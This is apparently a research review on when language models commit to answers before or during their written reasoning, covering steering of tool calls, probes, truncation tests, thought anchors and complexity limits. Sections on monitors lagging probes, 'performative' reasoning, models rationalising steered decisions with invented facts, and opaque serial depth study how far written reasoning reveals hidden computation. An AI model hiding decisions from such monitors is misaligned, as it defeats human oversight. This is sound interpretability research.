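| Model | When2Call, calls suppressed | When2Call, calls induced | BFCL, calls suppressed | BFCL, calls induced |
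|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives flip rates of 7 to 79%, although the weakest push flipped only 3% of GLM-Z1-9B's cases in one setting. As a control, the researchers tried a true-or-false direction from a logic task, with activations of similar size, and it flipped no cases in any setting. Because this is the stricter kind of control, the result makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the flips.

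In their best-known example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it can't play music and offers to adjust the volume. When steered towards calling the tool, it notices the same mismatch and wavers, then writes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and makes the call.

Steering the model in the other direction changed its reasoning, but not always its decision. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote that the tool might need a state as well as a city, and ended by asking the user for more details. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, it wrote 3.6 times as much reasoning as before, repeatedly questioning whether the tool accepts states, and then made exactly the same call.

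Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered reasoning into six categories. Counting only the cases where they agreed, 53 of Qwen3-4B's 58 induced calls on When2Call had invented support, meaning facts, values or user intentions with no basis in the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues think the model was rationalising a decision that the steering had imposed.

The task itself accounts for some of it, though. Many of the requests that shouldn't lead to a call lack a detail that the tool requires, so a model that calls the tool anyway has to make it up. Suppressing a call requires no invention, and the judges found no invented support in any of the 27 flips in that direction that they agreed on. They attributed 18 of those to inflated deliberation, meaning more hedging and second thoughts. If models generally defended new decisions with made-up reasons, some should have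 appeared in these flips too.

### What steering throughout leaves open

Unlike Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the model's state before the reasoning began, but they also changed its activity at every token of the reasoning and at the tool call itself. A flipped decision could therefore come from the change to the early state, from reasoning that drifted in the direction of the intervention, or from the change at the tool call.

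Their table suggests that the effect of steering depends partly on the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on than with it off, with rates of 62% and 29% for induced tool calls on When2Call. If the reasoning only rationalised a decision already made, writing it should not make the decision easier to change. Reasoning may just give the researchers hundreds more tokens to steer, but even then the effect builds up while the model writes.

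In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the unsteered model had written more reasoning, on average, in the cases that steering flipped than in those it did not. For induced calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 tokens for cases that flipped and 158 for those that did not. If long reasoning is a sign of a close decision, steering mostly changed close decisions, and the results provide the least evidence about cases where an early decision was firmest.

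Gong and colleagues changed whether Qwen3-8B called a tool by adding a vector to, or subtracting it from, the model's activity at one layer, only at the last token of the prompt. On held-out coding requests, adding the vector induced a call in every case where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it suppressed every call. The same vector, rescaled, worked just as well for web searches, database queries and emails, where a random vector of the same length changed nothing. In long conversations with many tools, adding it induced 70% of possible calls and subtracting it suppressed 37%, compared with 0% and 1.5% for a random vector.

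Wu and colleagues also steered once, at the last token of the prompt, and this changed which tool the model called in 56 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. At the last layer, where they ran their main test, this steering could affect only the first token of the tool's name.

In both experiments, the action comes immediately after the edited token. Gong and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and Wu and colleagues' prompts ended just before the tool's name. These experiments show that the state at the end of a prompt can control the next token. Making the same single edit with reasoning on, a few hundred tokens before the decision, would test the claim that Esakkiraja and colleagues want to make.

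### Strong beliefs and short arguments

The pattern in which hard cases got long reasoning also appears in models that nobody steered. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how strongly a model favoured an answer before reasoning, and then looked at what it wrote. Its measure comes from the probabilities P(A_i | Q) that the model gives to each of n possible answers when it has to answer directly:

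H = −(1 / log n) Σ P(A_i | Q) log P(A_i | Q)

H is the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With five options, H is about 0.14 if a model gives one option a probability of 96% and the others 1% each, and 1 if it gives all five the same probability. Low entropy counts as a strong belief.

The main analysis covered Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions. When the model's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, argued more for the answer it ended up supporting and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. Its reasoning also supported its original answer more often. When the model was confident in a wrong answer at the start, reasoning seldom corrected it.

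The researchers had four stronger language models vote on which answer the written reasoning supported, to separate cases where a model argued for the wrong answer from cases where it argued for one answer and gave another. When Mistral-7B was more confident in its initial mistakes, it argued for the wrong answer more often, but its tendency to follow its own reasoning changed much less. The initial belief therefore seems to have affected the final answer largely through the written reasoning. Such reasoning is biased from the start, but it may still produce the answer, which pure rationalisation does not.

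A second experiment gave one model the reasoning of another. It used only questions where the reasoning contained enough information and pointed to a different answer from the one the receiving model believed. When OLMo2-7B read Mistral-7B's reasoning on common-sense questions, it accepted the conclusion in 78% of cases where its own belief was weak and 50% where it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83% and 51%. On questions about social situations, the models accepted the conclusion less often at every strength of belief, and in only about 40% of cases where their belief was strong. So a model's prior belief can also limit the influence of reasoning that has already been written.

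Most of this evidence is correlational. An easy question may produce both a confident direct answer and a short explanation, with neither causing the other. The researchers calculated some of the correlations from averages over many questions, which removes noise and makes a pattern look stronger than it is for individual questions. Forcing a direct answer may also produce one that the model has not settled on when it starts to reason normally. The study included none of the newer reasoning models, which often reconsider an answer partway through.

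### Two results on reasoning models that seem to conflict

Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes were considerably less accurate than in the instruction-tuned models, except on the anachronism task. Steering had a negligible effect compared with orthogonal vectors on all four tasks, which fits their suspicion that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped up to 79% of decisions in other reasoning models and conclude that such models can encode a choice before they deliberate.

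The papers' probe results conflict less than their conclusions. Esakkiraja and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS 20B and could predict its tool decisions well before any reasoning, though the early readings matched the final ones less often than in their two main models. So in this model, a probe can predict a tool decision or an answer about an anachronism early, but has much more trouble with the other yes-or-no tasks. On maths problems, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that GPT-OSS 20B's provisional answers show real uncertainty during the earlier part of the reasoning. How early an answer can be predicted seems to depend at least as much on the kind of decision as on the kind of model.

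The steering results are harder to compare because nobody has steered the same model on both kinds of task. GPT-OSS 20B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique. Cox and colleagues steered it with their usual technique, starting only after the prompt, while Esakkiraja and colleagues steered their models during the prompt as well. A failure under these conditions is weak evidence that GPT-OSS 20B does not commit to an answer early.

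Whether a model defends an inserted idea may depend on how the idea is inserted. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) overwrote models' internal representations of what the user had just asked. The models defended the false version with invented support, and ordinary steering did not reproduce this. The paper's explanation is that a model can sometimes notice a foreign idea by comparing it with the input, but this check fails when the model's representation of the input is itself wrong.

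So reasoning models can probably start with an inclination towards one answer that affects what they write, at least when the prompt nearly settles the choice. GPT-OSS 20B's results on logic and maths give little reason to think that models usually have the answer to a multi-step problem before they start writing.

A model can also answer against its initial inclination. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Over 210 runs, half of them with reasoning on, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Nine of the 10 correct answers came with reasoning on. Reasoning had looked much more helpful in a first round, but Jo found that a length limit had cut off 31 runs before they reached an answer.

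Jo then used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. At the start of the response, before any reasoning, the oracle's reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in a recommendation to walk. Immediately before the recommendation, it was "walk" in 10 of those 16 runs and in 5 of the 6 that ended in a recommendation to drive, compared with 17% on unrelated text. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The sample is tiny, and since the reading was often "walk" just before the model recommended driving, the oracle may be picking up something other than the coming answer.

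## When during the written reasoning does the answer become settled?

If an answer isn't settled before the reasoning starts, it must become settled somewhere between the first sentence and the last. The oldest way to look for that point is to interrupt the reasoning and prompt the model for its answer.

### Cutting and corrupting short reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested when the answer becomes settled in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They cut each sample off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. Each time, they made the model answer and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning.

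To get one number per task, they plotted the share of matching answers against the amount of reasoning the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and it grows when more answers change or when they settle later. The table gives this area for five of the tasks, both for the test that cut the reasoning and for a second test that added a mistake to it.

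| Task | Area, reasoning cut | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

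On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers, and the answer seldom matched the final one until the last two steps. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers. The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how often reasoning changes the answer. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point but changed many answers, so it must have made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

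In the second test, a language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem was to find the share of a population that owns at least four televisions, which is 24% of 30%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. On every task, adding a mistake had a larger effect than cutting the reasoning. Some of that difference may come from resampling the rest of the reasoning, which can change the answer even without a mistake.

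Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reasoning might come from something other than its content. Strings of dots as long as the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the extra forward passes alone don't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy either, so it's unlikely that useful information is hidden in the exact phrasing.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. When models added 2 to 16 numbers, their answers stayed the same more often if the model was larger or the sum was easier. Here too, the models may have worked out an answer only when asked for one, so the results show that larger models need the written reasoning less, but not necessarily that they settle on an answer earlier.

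### Reading long reasoning as the model writes it

Reasoning models now write far more than four sentences. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full reasoning of two large ones, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

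At each point in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the letter that the model would eventually choose. They made one prediction with a probe of the model's activity, one by forced answering, and one with a *monitor*, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that was given only the text so far. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option. If the probe or the forced answer predicts the final letter well before the monitor does, the model has an answer available that its text doesn't yet reveal. They call such reasoning *performative*.

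On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates. The paper describes their starting accuracy there as around chance, but R1's probe and forced answer were initially both wrong on only about 40% of the questions. Two independent guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time, so answers to some of these harder questions were probably available early as well.

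To compare the cases, the researchers divided each response into twentieths, smoothed the accuracy curves and measured their slopes. The *performativity rate* is the average size of the difference:

rate = |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

Here Δ is how fast accuracy rises as the reasoning goes on. Suppose that over the whole reasoning, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are then 0.15 and 0.60, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.45. The researchers calculated the rate for forced answers in the same way.

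| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is a difference in slopes, so it shows how quickly the monitor catches up with the probe but not how far behind it is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would never reveal everything the probe could read. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same pace.

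The figure of 0.227 for GPT-OSS is harder to interpret because its responses have fewer steps, which makes the curves noisier. The researchers also trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, the GPT-OSS probe predicted 51% of final answers, averaged over the reasoning, compared with 68% for the R1 probe.

"Performative" is also a stronger word than the measurements support. The monitor could abstain while the probe always had to choose an answer letter, so the monitor was bound to lag behind the probe somewhat. Even if a model stated its answer in its first sentence, the monitor would have nothing to read before then. And a model may lean strongly towards an answer and still use its reasoning to check it.

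Two of R1's responses to MMLU-Redux questions illustrate this point. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's reading changed. Judged by the probe just before that step, the wrong answer would have looked about as settled as the one about the New World Order.

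Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained to imitate it. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This agrees with the earlier finding about size, but the 7B, 14B and 32B models differed little from one another. The probes failed at most layers of the 14B and 32B models, possibly because probe training was unstable, so the comparison partly reflects how well each probe worked.

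In the same two models, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. The researchers suggest that the interrupted model may have given an answer that fitted the calculation in progress rather than the final answer it would have reached.

### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these phrases were just as common when the answer was never in doubt, they would be little more than habit. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark each point where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

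Responses where R1's probe stayed confident throughout had 0.020 such turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that. Question difficulty could also explain some of the difference, since hard questions may cause both low confidence and more turning points.

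If backtracking reflects a change of belief, the two should also happen close together. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to backtrack within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as it was otherwise. On GPQA-Diamond there was no such link, and for GPT-OSS the pattern reversed between the two benchmarks. The results also varied with the size of the shift and the number of steps the researchers allowed. Backtracking is therefore a reasonable sign that the answer was uncertain at some point in the response, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's belief changed.

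The probe can also be used to stop the model once its answer is readable. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, however, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. In both cases, the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. So even on GPQA-Diamond, the harder benchmark, about half of R1's reasoning came after a point where stopping would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

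### A decision that seems to appear at the end

The same paper reports that an ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, failed almost completely. It predicted R1's final letter on MMLU-Redux with 32% accuracy, where chance is about 28%. The probe that worked was an *attention probe*, which can draw on every token so far. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q that scores the activity h_i at each token, and uses the scores to take a weighted average:

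α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

z = Σ_i α_i h_i

A classifier then predicts the letter from z. With this method, accuracy averaged 88% over the reasoning.

Yet Cox and colleagues had good results with linear probes before the reasoning, as did Esakkiraja and colleagues. Those probes always read the same position, whereas a probe in the middle of the reasoning reads a different word each time and can miss an answer stored at an earlier token. This may also explain the dip in the tool-choice readings. The tasks also differ, since a yes or no may follow from a general concept like implausibility, while the letter B means something different in every question.

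The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers trained the linear probe with settings that suited the attention probe, and even the attention probe fell to about 25% with a badly chosen learning rate. A more powerful probe might also compute the answer rather than read it from the model. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because random labels gave the probe nothing to learn. An attention probe is unlikely to have learned the answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, but it could combine the model's separate assessments of the four options into a choice the model hadn't yet made.

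The linear probe's failure affects how to interpret a result that seems to contradict early settling. Mendi and Bent also probed Qwen3-8B during its reasoning about whether to speak up. The AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75% of the way through, close to the text-only classifier's 0.631, and jumped to 0.976 only at the end. They conclude that the decision forms late and quite suddenly.

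The evidence that the decision was absent at the start is fairly good, since the same kind of probe did find an early decision in the model trained to decide at once. The flat stretch in the middle is less convincing, because linear probes at such points missed answers that Boppana and colleagues' attention probe could read. The jump at the end may partly reflect what is already written in the text.

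In Mendi and Bent's comparison with neutral filler, the first half of the reasoning already pushes the model towards its eventual decision. This suggests that something relevant is present by the halfway point, even though the probe there detects almost nothing beyond what is in the conversation. An attention probe on the same 196 examples could show whether the decision itself was already present.

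The model did have some information early on about the kind of help the conversation needed, such as a factual correction or a definition. A probe for this had an accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at its end, not far above the 0.29 from shuffled labels. Mendi and Bent interpret this to mean that the model recognises the situation when it reads the conversation and uses the reasoning to decide what to do. The result also depends on the format. With full conversations instead of three-line extracts, the early probe did somewhat better than the text-only classifier, though still far worse than the probe at the end.

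### Predicting success without knowing the answer

A probe can sometimes predict whether a model's answer will be correct before there is any sign of what that answer will be. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B 1,500 maths problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.84. David concludes that the models assess their own chances of success very early.

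A model's activity may predict that it will get a problem wrong before it has settled on an answer. The activity may reflect that the problem looks hard or belongs to a type the model usually gets wrong. Similarly, a teacher can often tell that a pupil will fail a problem without knowing which wrong number the pupil will write.

Difficulty alone could account for much of the probe's AUC of 0.84. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting that it would solve every easy problem and fail every hard one would give an AUC of about 0.77. The probe still reached 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than which group a problem came from. But difficulty also varies within each group, so the probe may still have been detecting difficulty.

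The length limit may also have affected the result. David stopped every response at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. The accuracy figures imply about 620 wrong answers. If the unfinished responses counted as wrong, the probe may largely have predicted which problems the model would finish within the limit.

In the study, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group as the reasoning got longer. It fell when all problems were pooled, because the model had already finished the easy ones. This fall could be mistaken for the model becoming less sure of itself.

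### Sentences that change the outcome

Resampling can show that an answer was not yet settled. If a model writes 100 continuations from the same point and half end in a different answer, its activity at that point had not fixed the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find the sentences that matter most. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, and the 20 responses averaged 144 sentences.

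For every sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set they used only those whose replacement sentence T differed in meaning. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

A is the answer when the sentence stays, and A′ is the answer when a different sentence replaces it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. In the train example, a sentence that raises the share of yes answers from 50% to 80% has an importance of about 0.22, while one that raises it from 78% to 80% has an importance of only about 0.001.

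Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, were more important on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When the same responses were tested with forced answering, calculations ranked highest instead. Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference with a problem asking how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

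The share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion later gave 419,430, which is 19 digits long in binary. Forced answering did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because a model interrupted there hasn't done the conversion yet and still gets the answer wrong.

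One could call this answer settled at either of two points. After sentence 13, the right answer had become much more likely, but the model could not produce it until after the calculation, some 20 sentences later. A plan can make the right answer likely before the model holds that answer in any form, in which case the model still needs the written steps to work it out.

The researchers chose problems on which the model was unreliable, so their results can't show how often an answer is unsettled at the start. The estimates are also noisy when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern of important sentences.

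Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stops coming back, and call this number the idea's *resilience*. They then calculate importance only from continuations in which the idea never reappears.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

Sometimes a single word settles the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token. At each position, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and generated 30 continuations from each. They weighted the results by probability to get the distribution of final answers at that position, then used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the distribution as the text went on. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they used only about 30 questions for most tasks.

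The share of answers with at least one sudden change was 0% for tracking a coin as people flip it, 27% for school word problems, 43% for MMLU questions and 63% for joining the last letters of four names. In most of the answers without a sudden change, the model stayed confident in one outcome throughout, which is consistent with either reliable reasoning or an early decision.

GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model than R1, which may explain why the 43% for MMLU seems inconsistent with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on nearly the same questions. Many of GPT-3.5's changes on MMLU also came near the end of the response. In one physics question, its final answer stayed uncertain until it wrote the value of an acceleration. It had a 54% chance of writing 9 as the first digit and a 29% chance of writing 8, and that digit decided which option it chose.

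Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. In one word problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at a certain point and $504 if it wrote another word there. *Forking Paths* used a large number of samples, so such jumps are less likely to be noise. *Forking Fast* (2026), which develops a method that needs less computation, confirms the general pattern: the likely answer stays stable for long stretches and changes abruptly a few times.

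Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say to some degree, whereas language models may decide as they go. The planning experiments with rhymes and articles show that this can't be true of every output, but it fits one of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, in which GPT-3.5 first had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all continuations ended in Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After this first step had determined the answer, the model supported it in the next step by falsely placing Mia Sara in the film that the question asked about.

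## Which problems cannot be settled without written steps?

The model that had to count the binary digits of 66666 could not give the right answer until it had written out the conversion. A stronger model might have found the answer within a single forward pass. For some problems, though, theory suggests that no *transformer* can do without written steps once the problem is long enough. A transformer is a stack of attention and MLP layers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

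### Following a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under cup 2. Someone swaps the cups at these positions, one pair after another:

2↔5, 1↔3, 4↔5, 2↔3, 1↔4, 1↔3, 2↔5, 3↔5, 1↔4, 1↔5

A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 4, 4, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 1. Each number is easy to work out because it depends on only the previous number and one swap. For the eighth, the model looks up the seventh number, 3, finds the eighth swap, 3↔5, and writes 5. A thousand swaps are therefore no harder than ten, except that there are more chances to make a mistake.

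If the model writes nothing, it has to work out the final position from the list in one pass. Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a model with 32 layers can do at most 32 layers of work in sequence. A longer list adds token positions that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

The model could merge neighbouring swaps into single shuffles instead of using a whole layer for each swap. Ten swaps become five shuffles, then three, then two, then one, which takes four rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so merging a long enough list will take more layers than the model has.

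Some versions of the game have a shortcut. With two cups, the ball ends where it started if the number of swaps is even, so the model only has to count them. Shuffles of three or four cups are more complicated, but they break down into stages of this kind. Mathematicians call such groups of shuffles *solvable*. Shuffles of five cups are not solvable, and nobody knows how to follow the ball through them in a fixed number of layers.

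### The theorems and their assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need very little memory (about log n) |
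| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n (such as n² or n³) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate can read and count any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n written steps would help, where n is the length of the input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain intuitively that log n steps add little because they allow so few possible texts that a wide enough circuit could try them all at once.

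Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer that writes one step per shuffle can tell whether a list of shuffles returns five cups to their starting positions, while a transformer that writes no steps can't do this for lists of every length. Tracking a single ball under the cups is equally hard. To prove that writing helps, they treat each token as one gate of a circuit. The model computes the gate's value, writes it down and reads it back in at the bottom layer, so it can carry out any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens.

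The limit on models that answer without written steps rests on three assumptions. First, the number of layers stays fixed however long the list gets. Second, the precision of the numbers inside the model, measured in digits, grows no faster than log n. Third, TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that includes problems solvable by merging in pairs, such as the shuffles above. Researchers widely believe the third assumption, but nobody has proved it. If the precision doesn't grow at all, a single pass can't tell odd from even on long enough lists, so it fails with two cups as well.

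The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal also had to idealise the attention layers to prove those results, though not to prove the limits.

A limit of this kind also leaves open the possibility that a single pass fails on only a few lists and is right about all the others. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy, averaged over inputs, that any computation of fixed depth can reach. They studied the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long random lists of such shuffles, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same accuracy as a blind guess.

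### What follows for a list of ten

The theorems concern lists of swaps that grow without limit, so they don't show that a list of ten needs written steps. For any fixed length, a large enough transformer could give the answer in one pass.

He and colleagues measured how many shuffles small transformers can track when training supplies the running result at every position. On the 60-arrangement task, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles in one pass. The 4-layer model must have merged several shuffles per layer. A model with dozens of layers should therefore have more than enough depth for ten swaps, if it has learned how to do them.

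Large language models may well not have learned to track shuffles without written steps. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same puzzle in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without written steps, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. With its full reasoning, the 32B model got 62% right at that length. He and colleagues count this as support for their theory, but a two-layer transformer tracked eight shuffles, so having too few layers can hardly explain the failures at four. More likely, the Qwen models had never learned to do this silently. The Qwen models' version was also harder, because they had to look up the effect of each rotation in a table in the prompt.

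In another test, He and colleagues used a solvable group, for which a shortcut exists. Small models trained to answer without written steps solved only a quarter of the 128-step problems, because they had not learned the whole shortcut. So a model can need written steps in practice for a problem it could in theory solve without them.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts it at no more than 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model with an input of 256,000 tokens. Each unit of depth must be far smaller than a layer, and the figure is only an upper limit, so it can't show whether a particular question needs written steps.

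Such measures are more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent open models. A new design could change that quickly. DiffusionGemma revises a block of text over several rounds, and its upper limit is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model if nobody can read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if people can.

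### Text that stores results without explaining them

Even when a problem needs written steps, the theorems show only that the text must carry information from one pass to the next, not that it must report what the model computed. He and colleagues point out that the text need not be faithful or readable.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares written reasoning to the notes of a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and before each wipe they can add one word to the board. They can still solve the problem by leaving themselves partial results, but the board won't show the thinking done within each ten seconds, and they may write in a private code. On this view, written reasoning is the stored *state* of a computation, meaning whatever the next pass needs to continue.

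Their other example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one depends on all those before it:

C_n = Σ C_i C_(n−1−i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

The sixth Catalan number is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that writes the sequence this way needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" is not an explanation of the calculation. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

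This establishes what is possible, but Levy and colleagues go further and state flatly that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite show omissions and mismatches in some cases. In the cups example, a list of true positions leaves out how the model did each lookup, but a reader can still learn from it where the ball was.

The memory-wipe analogy is also slightly misleading about early decisions. Levy and colleagues note that a model can recompute from the text whatever its earlier passes worked out, so an early leaning towards an answer can last throughout the reasoning without appearing in the written steps.

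### Dots in place of words

Text written before an answer can help a model even when the text is meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits, added position by position, give sums that all end in 0. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer, but did far worse on the longer lists without the dots, even after five times as much training.

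Each filler dot gives the model another position to work at. At each one, it can add a different pair of numbers, then look in the next layer for a third number that completes the sum. This works because the pairs don't depend on one another. Dots let the model do more work in parallel but don't add sequential steps, so they wouldn't help it track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. The skill was also hard to learn, and the model picked it up only when its training included worked solutions that split the problem into independent pairs.

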